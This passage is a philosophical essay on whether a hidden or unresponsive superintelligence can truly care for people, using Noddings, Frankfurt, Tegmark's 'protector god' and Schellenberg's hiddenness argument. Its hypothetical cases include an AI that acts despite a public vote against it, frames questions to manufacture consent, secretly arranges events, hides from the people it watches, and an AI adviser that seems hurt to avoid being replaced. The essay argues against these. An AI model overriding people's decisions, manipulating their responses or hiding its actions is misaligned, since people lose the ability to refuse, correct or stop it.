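Endorsement may even matter more as the carer becomes more capable. People can check a human carer's work in other ways, such as by getting a second opinion. They would often be unable to check a superintelligence's reasoning, so accepting or declining its help might be most of the control they had left. But their endorsement would mean little unless they could also stop the superintelligence's care, and the proposals mostly don't explain how they would do that.

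### A carer who already knows the answer

A serious objection to all this is that human carers wait for a response because they can't directly know what other people think and feel. A superintelligence that could predict every response would have no reason to wait, and asking would only delay its help. We already admire carers who anticipate what people want. A nurse who knows that an old man likes the window open at night doesn't make him ask for it every evening.

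In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on related predictions. It would work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be, and act where everyone's idealized wishes agreed. Prinzing objects that this would take astronomical computing power, that nobody has an example of an idealized wish for a machine to learn from, and that hermits and Wall Street traders would agree on little beyond food and shelter. These objections show that the predictions would be difficult, but not that an AI able to make them would still have to ask anyone. Prinzing comes closer to giving a reason to ask when he says that autonomy is part of well-being, so a loving superintelligence would be strongly averse to imposing its own idea of the good on people.

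One reply is that people often don't have a settled wish until they have expressed it, which goes further than Noddings' advice to identify needs in conversation. Noddings describes an eight-year-old who storms into the kitchen, throws his books on the floor and says that his teacher is mean and stupid. His mother resists telling him not to throw things, sympathizes and asks what happened. As she becomes indignant on his behalf, he relaxes enough to say that it wasn't that bad. They can then discuss whose fault it was and what he might do differently. If she had predicted the whole conversation and told him at the door that it wasn't that bad, he would have been furious, even though she was right.

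Rousse makes the same point about values in general. He thinks people generate values by finding words for what matters to them, committing themselves to it and acting on it with others, and he denies that values exist beforehand for an AI company to elicit and encode. One of his examples is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women see more clearly how men were mistreating them at work and organize against it. Before they had the phrase, many could have said that something was wrong, but it is doubtful that they already had a precise demand that a clever observer could have discovered.

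Even if a superintelligence could predict the boy's conversations as well as his first outburst, it would still have to decide which conversation should count. He might talk to a grandfather who thinks that boys complain too much, or to a friend who hates the same teacher, and come away from each with a different view of what had happened. His state of mind when he comes through the door may not settle the choice, in which case the superintelligence would be making up his mind for him. Yudkowsky wanted people's present wishes to guide how the AI idealizes them, which helps a little, but an angry boy has no wishes about which conversation should count.

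The other reply is that predicting that someone would agree is different from getting their agreement. If you take your neighbour's car because you know he would have lent it to you, you are right about him but you don't have his permission. When someone agrees, he uses his authority over the matter and takes on some responsibility for what follows, and neither happens when his agreement is only predicted, however accurately.

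This second reply has limits. Predicted agreement seems good enough when asking is impossible, as when doctors treat an unconscious man, or when the matter is trivial, as when a friend borrows a pen. A superintelligence could ask almost anybody almost anything with very little effort, so it could rarely claim that asking was impossible. But people would soon tire of answering, so they might sensibly give general permission for small things and keep the important decisions for themselves.

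The objection therefore works mainly against the claim that a carer needs response for information. Even then, it assumes a superintelligence that makes no mistakes in its predictions, since one that was usually right would still need people to tell it when it was wrong.

### A carer who can produce the answer

A superintelligence that could predict how people would respond to anything it did could also choose its actions to get the response it wanted. Suppose it asked a town whether it should run the local hospital, and it could truthfully describe the plan either as giving the nurses more time or as handing over control. It might know that 70% would agree if it used the first description, and only 30% if it used the second.

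Noddings says a good teacher resists the temptation to manipulate a child or squeeze him into a mould. But she also thinks a teacher must arrange the child's surroundings to challenge him, and calls the adult's power over him "awesome". The arranging becomes manipulation if the teacher decides for him, because the commitment to any particular possibility "must be the child's". A teacher can respect this by putting interesting things within his reach and waiting to see what he does.

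A perfect predictor could not wait to see in this sense, because it would know which book the child would pick from any shelf it arranged. Leaving the choice to him might then look much the same as making it for him. The superintelligence could still arrange things for reasons other than getting the answer it hoped for. In the town's case, it could give people whatever helped them understand the question, tell them how each wording would affect the vote, and leave the hospital alone if they voted no. It would also help if somebody else asked the question. The Institute for Ethics in AI wants AI to strengthen collective decision-making, and mentions vTaiwan, a platform for public participation in Taiwan. People who argue among themselves before they vote depend less on the wording an AI prefers, provided it isn't also steering the argument.

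Noddings gives two reasons for never demanding a response. The first is that nobody can be freely himself on command. This reason is weaker against a superintelligence, which could arrange for people to smile, confide in it and feel that they were doing so of their own accord, all without demanding anything. The second is that extracting a response treats the other person as an object, which applies just as well when the carer succeeds in getting one.

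Manufactured response also causes trouble for the definition on page 69. Suppose a father who truly loves his daughter secretly gives her a drug that makes her feel loved. He cares for her and she recognizes that he does, so the relation seems to satisfy both clauses, but hardly anyone would call it complete. Noddings could exclude the case by pointing out that X, here the daughter, has to receive the care honestly, and that she requires a spontaneous response on page 78. The drug also spoils what the daughter's response would ordinarily do for her father. Her smile is evidence only that the drug works, and if he understands this, it will give him little pleasure.

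It would be unreasonable to require a superintelligence to have no influence on how people respond to it. Every parent influences whether her children love her, mostly by being lovable. If a superintelligence won people's trust by being honest and useful for many years, there would be nothing wrong with that. Its influence would be a problem if it would have produced the same trust whether or not the superintelligence deserved it.

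### Whether people would owe it a response

Noddings ends her chapter on the cared-for with what she calls the ethics of being cared-for. Her example is a mother who says she cares for her son, or at least doesn't deny it, although he doesn't feel that she cares. Noddings thinks he should still respond as if she did, for as long as they have to remain in contact.

Part of her reason is self-interest. Parents, doctors and teachers often do things for our own good, and the Bible promises long life to those who honour their parents. But she warns that respect and obedience may only show that the son has stopped being a subject and become one of his mother's objects. He should turn freely to his own projects, pursue them vigorously and tell his mother about them spontaneously. He should feel guilty only about his own failures, not hers. This is a strange duty, because he must deliberately do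 something that is valuable because nobody makes him do it, and Noddings admits that his situation is very difficult.

People might never be able to leave a superintelligence's care, so Noddings' condition about remaining in contact could always hold. Even so, they would owe it little beyond getting on with their lives and being open about how things were going. They would not owe it obedience, and if it had set out to make them happy, they would have no reason to feel guilty about being miserable. Under Kittay's duty to receive care graciously, they would also owe it some courtesy.

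It is less clear that they would owe this to the superintelligence. The son's openness helps a mother who might otherwise wear out or fall into anguish. A carer that could not wear out would lose much less if people were sullen with it. But people might still owe honest responses to one another. If a superintelligence gave a man bad medical advice and he politely said nothing, his politeness would do the machine little good, and the next patient might get the same advice.

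The son could also respond with what Noddings calls ethical heroism, reading his mother's acts charitably despite his doubts. He might manage this because he has long received real care, perhaps from the same mother before she became anxious about herself. Noddings thinks such heroism is impossible for someone who experiences nobody as caring. People who loved one another could presumably show it towards a superintelligence.

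People would be unwise to give a superintelligence the benefit of the doubt about whether it cares for them. A grown son who does this with his difficult mother risks little more than some unpleasant visits. If a whole population did it with a superintelligence, people would respond the same way whether or not the machine was still attending to them, and nobody would find out that it had stopped until the damage was serious. People can be charitable about a machine's motives and still report plainly what it did to them.

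Noddings thinks that people more often pretend for the sake of a needy carer, which makes them carers instead of the cared-for. Suppose a woman finds her AI adviser useless but keeps it because it seems hurt whenever she mentions replacing it. She is now looking after the adviser, even if it presents itself as her carer.

This would not always be bad. Noddings says if the supposed carer recognizes the reversal and responds to it, the relation can become fully caring with the roles exchanged. Gopnik thinks if truly autonomous AI arrives, we will have to care for it and help it form its own goals. Rousse reports a similar idea from the writer Brian Christian, who compares training AI to raising a child and expects the child to become the caretaker once it is the more capable of the two. On this view, a superintelligence might relate to people roughly as a grown daughter relates to her ageing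 father. He can accept her help with the shopping and still argue with her about whether he should be driving. He doesn't have to pretend to be content, and if she cares about him, she would rather know what he thinks.

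## Whether care that is hidden, misread or refused is still care

Suppose a superintelligence stops an epidemic in a port city. A traveller arrives with a new and dangerous respiratory virus, and two days later the superintelligence finds traces of it in the sewage. It turns up the ventilation in trains and hospital wards, gets the right drug to three pharmacies, and arranges for the traveller's meetings to fall through so that he stays in his hotel. Eleven people fall ill and all recover, whereas thousands would have died if it had not acted.

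We can tell this story in four ways, each with the same effect on people's health. In the hidden version, nobody knows that the superintelligence exists, and doctors put the eleven cases down to a bad cold. In the misread version, people know that a computer system runs the ventilation and the drug supplies. Some credit luck for the healthy winter, and others think of the system as a working utility, like the drains. Nobody considers that it might be concerned about them.

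In the refused version, the superintelligence explains the danger and offers to help. People believe it means well but vote to rely on their own doctors, and it acts anyway. In the unresponsive version, people thank it, question it and complain about draughty trains, but it registers none of this. It made a plan years ago, and it monitors sewage and ventilation without attending to anybody.

The writers below did not discuss an unacknowledged superintelligent carer, so the table extends what they said about students, patients and plants. The recognition reading of Noddings requires people to recognize the care as care, while the response reading requires only that they visibly thrive because of it.

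| View | Hidden | Misread | Refused | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noddings, recognition reading | No caring relation | No caring relation | Only if people still feel cared for | No caring relation |
| Noddings, response reading | Only if staying well is a response | Only if staying well is a response | Perhaps, since people do answer | No caring relation |
| Slote | Caring | Caring | Caring, if it listened to them | Not caring |
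| Kittay | Not yet care | Not yet care | Not care, unless people come to endorse it | Not care, despite the thanks |
| Bennett | Care, but not the best | Care, but not the best | Poor care, or none | Poor care, or none |
| Engster | Doubtful, since it never asks | Good, if people can question it | Doubtful, since it overrules them | Bad care |
| Bubeck | Not care | Not care | Not care | Not care |

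### Where the verdicts differ

Some of these verdicts don't conflict, because Noddings judges the relation, Slote judges the carer and Engster judges the quality of the care. Bubeck excludes all four versions only because they lack face-to-face contact. If the superintelligence had vaccinated people in person, Bubeck could count even the unresponsive version as care.

The response reading has more trouble with the hidden version than it had with the boy who watched birds, whose teacher could see him change. Someone who doesn't catch a virus behaves as he would have if there had been no virus. Much ordinary care also produces no visible response. A mother who moves the bleach to a high shelf gets no response from the toddler who never drinks it, and nobody doubts that she is looking after him. But she also feeds him and makes him laugh, so moving the bleach is one act within a relation to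 which he responds all day. On the response reading, preventing an epidemic would probably not be enough to give the superintelligence a caring relation with the residents, but it could have one if it also did things that visibly helped them grow.

When people could recognize the superintelligence's care but misread it, Kittay's and Bennett's views both give the superintelligence a reason to correct the mistake. On Bennett's view, recognition would make the care better. On Kittay's, the superintelligence has not yet cared for these people at all, so the reason is much stronger.

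Noddings would probably also ask why people misread the care. In a passage that Bennett quotes, she writes that a cared-for who perceives the carer's attitude and denies it is in "an internal state of untruth". A woman who half senses that the system is concerned about her, but tells herself that it is only a utility, would be in that state. A neighbour who has never noticed any concern would only be mistaken about the system. Bennett doubts that a carer could tell the two apart. A superintelligence perhaps could, but people would have good reason to be wary if it told them they were denying its care.

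In the refused version, people who vote no are like a wife who rejects her friend's advice but knows the friend means well. On the recognition reading, they start out closer to a caring relation with the superintelligence than people who enjoy the benefits and attribute them to luck. The superintelligence then puts this at risk by acting anyway, since people who are treated after saying no may well feel like objects it manages.

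Kittay's view is awkward to apply here because an epidemic isn't a private matter. Suppose that 60% of people voted no. A woman who voted yes endorses what the superintelligence did and her neighbour does not, so on Kittay's view it has cared for her but not for him, although it did the same thing for both. A nurse can usually treat one patient and leave another alone, but ventilating a train affects every passenger. If the superintelligence had obeyed the vote, the neighbour's children, who had no vote, would have caught the virus too. It could still have warned everyone and kept the drug ready for those who asked, but some people would have died. Engster's standard includes both respect for people and concern for their good, and it isn't obvious how he would weigh them here.

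Nearly everyone rejects the unresponsive version, although people there are as healthy as in the others and much more grateful. Their thanks are sincere, but the superintelligence they thank never considered them. Even Kittay, who gives great weight to uptake, would probably reject this version, because she holds that care must aim at a person's flourishing for their own sake. She also told Potma that good care takes the particular person's perspective as far as possible.

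### Not needing a response and being closed to one

Two volunteers deliver hot meals to old people without expecting thanks. One notices that a man has left his fish untouched for three weeks and brings him something else. The other would keep bringing him fish for years. Both can work without acknowledgement, but only the second is closed to response, since nothing the man does changes what she does for him.

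It is easy to confuse a superintelligence that doesn't depend on a response with one that doesn't want a response, because both would carry on when nobody thanked them. Not depending on a response is compatible with caring, since a carer acts for the other person's sake. Noddings writes that the carer "wants but never demands" a free response, and she can want it without depending on it.

Being closed to response is different, because engrossment consists in receiving the other person. If nothing from him could reach the carer, she would have only her own view of him. Noddings also cites the philosopher Gabriel Marcel's observation that when people for whom we do not exist talk at us, they throw us back on ourselves. The residents in the unresponsive version are in this position, even if they take years to notice.

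Caring for someone seems to require continued attention, even if the carer attended so well at first that no more is needed. Suppose a dying father works out what his young daughter will need and sets up a trust fund that pays for all of it until she is 25. He certainly cared for her, but it would be odd to say that he or the fund is caring for her now. She has what he provided and evidence that he once cared. A superintelligence that studied people closely and then never looked at them again would be in much the same position as the fund.

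A carer can also be open on some matters and closed on others. A surgeon may listen carefully when her patient says where he would prefer the scar, but ignore him when he says she needn't wash her hands. A carer who was closed on every matter would not be engrossed at all, but one who is closed only on some may still be engrossed, though less fully, and a lot depends on which matters they are.

### A carer that watches people and hides from them

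A superintelligence that watched people closely but hid from them would be a harder case. Unlike the one that registers nothing, it would notice when they frowned and change its plans in response. But people could not ask it what it was doing or tell it to stop.

Similarly, a mother might let her seven-year-old walk to school alone for the first time and follow him at a distance, hiding behind parked cars. He can't question her or send her home, because he doesn't know she is there. Yet she is plainly engrossed in him, and she hesitates when he hesitates at the crossing. So hiding does not by itself remove engrossment.

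But the boy whose mother secretly follows him also sees her at breakfast. If he says he would hate being followed, she will have to think about that. If she were still secretly following him when he was 40, we would begin to suspect that she was attending more to her own fears than to him. People would have no chance like the boy's to object to a superintelligence that always hid.

The hidden superintelligence might try to make up for this by listening in. If it hears a man say over dinner that he can't bear people interfering with his health, it might leave his health alone from then on. This gives him a sort of veto, which he wouldn't have if it ignored the remark. But he may only have been complaining about his wife's comments on his diet. A human friend who was unsure could ask him, whereas the superintelligence has to guess, and he can't correct it because he doesn't know that it has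 guessed.

A watcher like this takes in what people do and say among themselves, but nothing they might say to it. That seems enough for it to be engrossed in them to some extent. I would hesitate to call its attention complete, however much it knew, because it has shut out questions, complaints and refusals about its own conduct, the responses most likely to show that it is treating people badly. Even if it predicted them all correctly, people would still not have had the chance to refuse.

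### Tegmark's protector god

The best-known hidden carer in writing on AI is the "protector god", one of the possible futures in the physicist Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). This almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI tries to make people as happy as possible, but it never steps in where doing so would stop them feeling that they run their own lives. It also conceals itself so successfully that many people doubt it is there. Tegmark suggests that such an AI might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way "we'd dismiss as luck", or give people ideas for useful technologies while they slept. It would presumably deal with a dangerous virus much as in the hidden version of the epidemic.

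The protector god is much less closed than the unresponsive superintelligence, since it closely monitors everything people do. Tegmark contrasts it with the "benevolent dictator", an AI that provides for people's basic needs and pleasures. According to Conn's (2017) summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, everybody knows that this AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. People can therefore recognize the dictator's care, but they have less freedom than under the protector god, which hides its care. Noddings wants a carer to leave people free and to give care they can recognize.

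Tegmark's protector god preserves people's *feeling* of being in control, and lets them make their own decisions only "mostly". He says this perceived freedom makes people happier overall. Suppose a teacher secretly corrected her students' exam papers before they went to the examiners. The students would feel capable, and might be happier for it, but they would be wrong about whose work had passed. Similarly, people's pride in having avoided a nuclear war would rest partly on a false belief about who had prevented it.

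One drawback Tegmark lists is that the protector god would let some preventable suffering happen so as not to make its existence too obvious. He compares this with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers learn of German submarine attacks in advance but stop only a fraction of them, so that the Germans won't realize someone has broken their code. The comparison illustrates the drawback but does less to justify it, because the codebreakers hid from an enemy for the sake of the people they were protecting, while the protector god hides from the people it protects. If it let the virus spread in one city to avoid suspicion, people there would die to preserve other people's feeling of freedom, and it could not have asked any of them whether they thought this worthwhile.

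Another drawback is that the protector god might limit technological progress to keep people from ever detecting it. This is the strongest reason to think that it would be closed in a way that damages care. Noddings describes a parent who, as her child learns, "welcomes his growing competence and independence." A carer who held her child back to keep him from finding out what she was doing would put her own concealment before his growth, which is roughly the reverse of motivational displacement. Tegmark says only that the protector god may do this, and one that eventually let people detect it would avoid the problem.

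### Schellenberg's argument about a loving God

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about whether a loving being would hide. In his 1993 book *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason*, J. L. Schellenberg argued that the hiddenness of God is evidence that there is no God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* gives the latest version of his argument, which in simplified form goes like this:

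1. If God exists, God perfectly loves every person there is.
2. A God who perfectly loved people would always be open to a conscious, reciprocal relationship with anyone capable of one.
3. If God were always open in this way, everyone capable of such a relationship would believe in God, except those who were resisting it.
4. Some people capable of it don't believe in God and are not resisting.
5. So God does not exist.

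In Schellenberg's argument, God is open to a relationship with people if nothing God does or leaves undone would prevent them from having one if they tried. God would not have to seek people out or force a relationship on them, and people could still turn away, for instance by avoiding the evidence. But Schellenberg thinks nobody can begin a conscious relationship with someone they don't believe exists, and nobody can start believing something just by choosing to. So a God who withheld the evidence would have shut people out. To support the fourth premise, he points to honest seekers who remain atheists, whole cultures that lacked the idea of a personal God, and people who have lost their faith and would love to have it back.

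Schellenberg's God does not need anyone to respond but leaves everyone able to, so his idea of openness fits the distinction between not needing a response and being closed to one. His account demands more than Noddings' in one way, because it requires people to believe that God exists, whereas on hers an infant can respond without any such belief. But he applies this requirement only to people capable of a conscious relationship.

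If we replace God with a superintelligence that we have supposed exists and hides, we have reason to doubt that it loves people perfectly, rather than that it exists. Suppose a man in the port city begins to suspect that something is watching over it. He says aloud in his kitchen that if anyone is there, he would like to talk. The superintelligence hears him and stays silent. By Schellenberg's standard, it is not open to a relationship with him. It could still love him imperfectly, as most of us love one another, but its silence would count against it.

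### Replies to Schellenberg

Several replies to Schellenberg hold that God might have a reason to wait before revealing himself. *Love That Takes Time* (King 2021) gives the example of a father whose young daughter has been living abroad with the man who kidnapped her. The kidnapper raised her as his own and warned her about strangers who lie to children about being their real parents. When her father finds her, he is desperate to be part of her life but fears she will reject him if he introduces himself at once, so he conceals who he is at first and works towards a relationship in other ways. King argues that the father is open to a relationship with her the whole time, so Schellenberg must be wrong to think that openness rules out hiding even briefly.

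That seems right about King's father, who hides so that his daughter can eventually know him. The same reasoning would excuse a superintelligence that hid during the epidemic to avoid a panic and explained itself afterwards. It would not excuse Tegmark's protector god, which hides so that people will never know it.

King reports Schellenberg's example of a father who finds his long-lost daughter just as she is competing at the Olympics, and says nothing until afterwards because the shock might ruin her performance. Schellenberg accepts that a loving father might do this, but he thinks God would never have to, because God could give people every good within a relationship. A superintelligence could also do some good openly, such as preventing epidemics. It probably could not give people the feeling of being in sole control of their destiny while openly controlling a good deal of it, but that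 feeling would be mistaken.

Other philosophers argue that if God's existence were obvious, people would lose some moral freedom, or some of their responsibility for one another's well-being. This is a serious concern for an AI, because people might stop training epidemiologists if they knew a superintelligence would stop every outbreak. But if it stopped every outbreak in secret, epidemiologists would have only the appearance of responsibility. The argument therefore gives a superintelligence a stronger reason to do less, and to tell people what it is leaving to them, than to do everything in secret.

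Another reply is that Schellenberg has chosen the wrong kind of love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion that perfect love might resemble a benevolent reconstructive surgeon's love for her patient more than a mother's for her child. If so, God might only have to make it possible for us to flourish. I think this is the most promising reply for a superintelligence, since it is far from clear that people would want an intimate relationship with the system that runs their water supply. But a surgeon also asks for her patient's consent and tells him afterwards what she did. Her benevolence would not reassure people much if she operated on them secretly in their sleep. So the comparison would allow a superintelligence to be distant but not hidden.

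Some critics deny that a relationship requires belief, because one might relate to God through hope, or by thinking God's existence likely enough to act on. Yadav suggests that people can share in God's mind and will by looking after creation well, even if they don't believe in God. This resembles the response reading of Noddings, since people would complete the relation through what they do without recognizing the other party. By the same reasoning, the residents of the port city might relate to the superintelligence by looking after one another as it would wish, but this would not help anyone who wanted to object to something it had done.

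The sceptical reply is that God may stay hidden for good reasons that people can't know. A superintelligence could also have reasons that nobody else understood. But many believers think they have independent grounds to trust God's goodness, whereas the goodness of a hidden superintelligence is what we are trying to judge. If we accepted that it may have reasons we can't grasp, we would excuse a cruel superintelligence as readily as a kind one.

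Broadhurst (2025) offers a more unusual reply in *Non-Identity Reasoning and the Hiddenness Argument*. Particular people can come into existence only under certain circumstances, which may include other people's honest disbelief, so a God who loved those particular people might have allowed that disbelief. A superintelligence that had hidden for two centuries could say something similar to everyone alive, since their grandparents might never have met in a more open world. But this would be a reason only for having hidden in the past, not for continuing to hide from people who already exist.

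### Anonymous donors, comatose patients and Frankfurt's account of love

The opposing view is that care depends on the carer's concern for the other person, whether or not that person can respond. Anonymous donors are the most familiar examples. A donor who pays off a family's hospital debt anonymously spares them any sense of obligation. Most people would admire her more for this, and it would be strange to tell her that she would have cared better if she had given the family a way to respond.

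Even so, this family knows that somebody was kind to them, and they could send the money back. A stronger example is one in which the recipient never finds out. Suppose a father learns that his grown-up daughter, who has broken with him, can't afford to finish her degree. He invents a scholarship and makes sure she wins it. For years he asks mutual friends how she is doing, and he is overjoyed when she graduates. His secrecy prevents her from responding to him or refusing his help, but he obviously loves her. If he hid only because gratitude would embarrass her, he did nothing very wrong. If he hid because he knew she would refuse his money, he wronged her a little, but he still loves her.

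This example seems to me decisive against any claim that hiding one act from the other person, even permanently, rules out caring. It doesn't show that he could have treated her this way in everything and still been caring. If he had also secretly chosen her flat, her friends and her employer, we would start to doubt whether he was attending to her at all or only to his plans for her.

Care for comatose patients also supports the opposing view. A nurse washes an unconscious man, turns him every few hours and tells him what she is about to do. We readily call this care, and Bennett uses such a patient to argue that care doesn't require recognition. But the nurse is still open to response. If the man's eyelid flickered, she would stop and look, and if he woke up and asked her to leave him alone, she would take it seriously. She would remain willing to listen even if his doctors were certain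 that he would never wake. The man can't respond because of his injury, whereas people who are awake can't respond to a hidden superintelligence because it hides from them.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt provides the theory behind this view. *Some Mysteries of Love* (Frankfurt, 2000) describes love as roughly "a disinterested concern for the flourishing of what is loved", meaning that the lover wants the beloved's good for its own sake. Frankfurt thinks love is more a matter of the will than of feeling or belief, and that its purest human examples are parents' love for infants and small children. He also thinks a person can love a country, a tradition or an ideal such as social justice. His account doesn't require the beloved to return the love or even notice it, and an ideal can't do either.

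Frankfurt's account would also remove the worry, raised by Noddings' criteria for obligation, that a superintelligence might find human responses too slight to matter. He says he loved his children before he knew much about their merits, and that they are precious to him because he loves them. On this view, people would not have to impress a superintelligence for it to love them.

Frankfurt distinguishes love from charity. Someone devoted to helping the sick may not mind which sick people he helps, while a lover accepts no substitute for the person he loves. McKeever (2019), in *What Can We Learn about Romantic Love from Harry Frankfurt's Account*, gives the example of someone who hands money to a homeless woman out of real concern and then forgets about her. The gift is disinterested, but it isn't love, because the giver has not taken the woman's interests as their own. A superintelligence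 that stopped an epidemic in one city only because it wanted fewer people to die, and would have been just as willing to save a different city, would be charitable in this sense. To love the residents, it would have to care about each of them in particular, which it might be able to do.

Taking someone's interests as one's own carries a risk, however. Frankfurt treated Agamemnon's killing of his daughter Iphigenia as a kind of self-sacrifice, because he identified with her. Whiting (2025) challenges this, and contrasts it with views on which we love someone as a separate person whose value doesn't depend on us. The objection also applies to the protector god. If it let a city fall ill to keep its secret and felt the loss as its own, it might think it had made the sacrifice, when the people who died had made it.

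Frankfurt's account therefore allows a hidden superintelligence to love people, but it does not follow that hiding would be loving. Someone who loves a tradition has no reason to ask it anything, whereas most people have an interest in knowing who is making decisions about their lives and in being able to object. Frankfurt says a lover takes the beloved's interests as reasons for acting, so a superintelligence that loved people would have a reason to show itself, even if it needed nothing from them. Other reasons might easily outweigh this one for a few weeks while a virus was spreading, but it is much harder to think of one that would outweigh it permanently.
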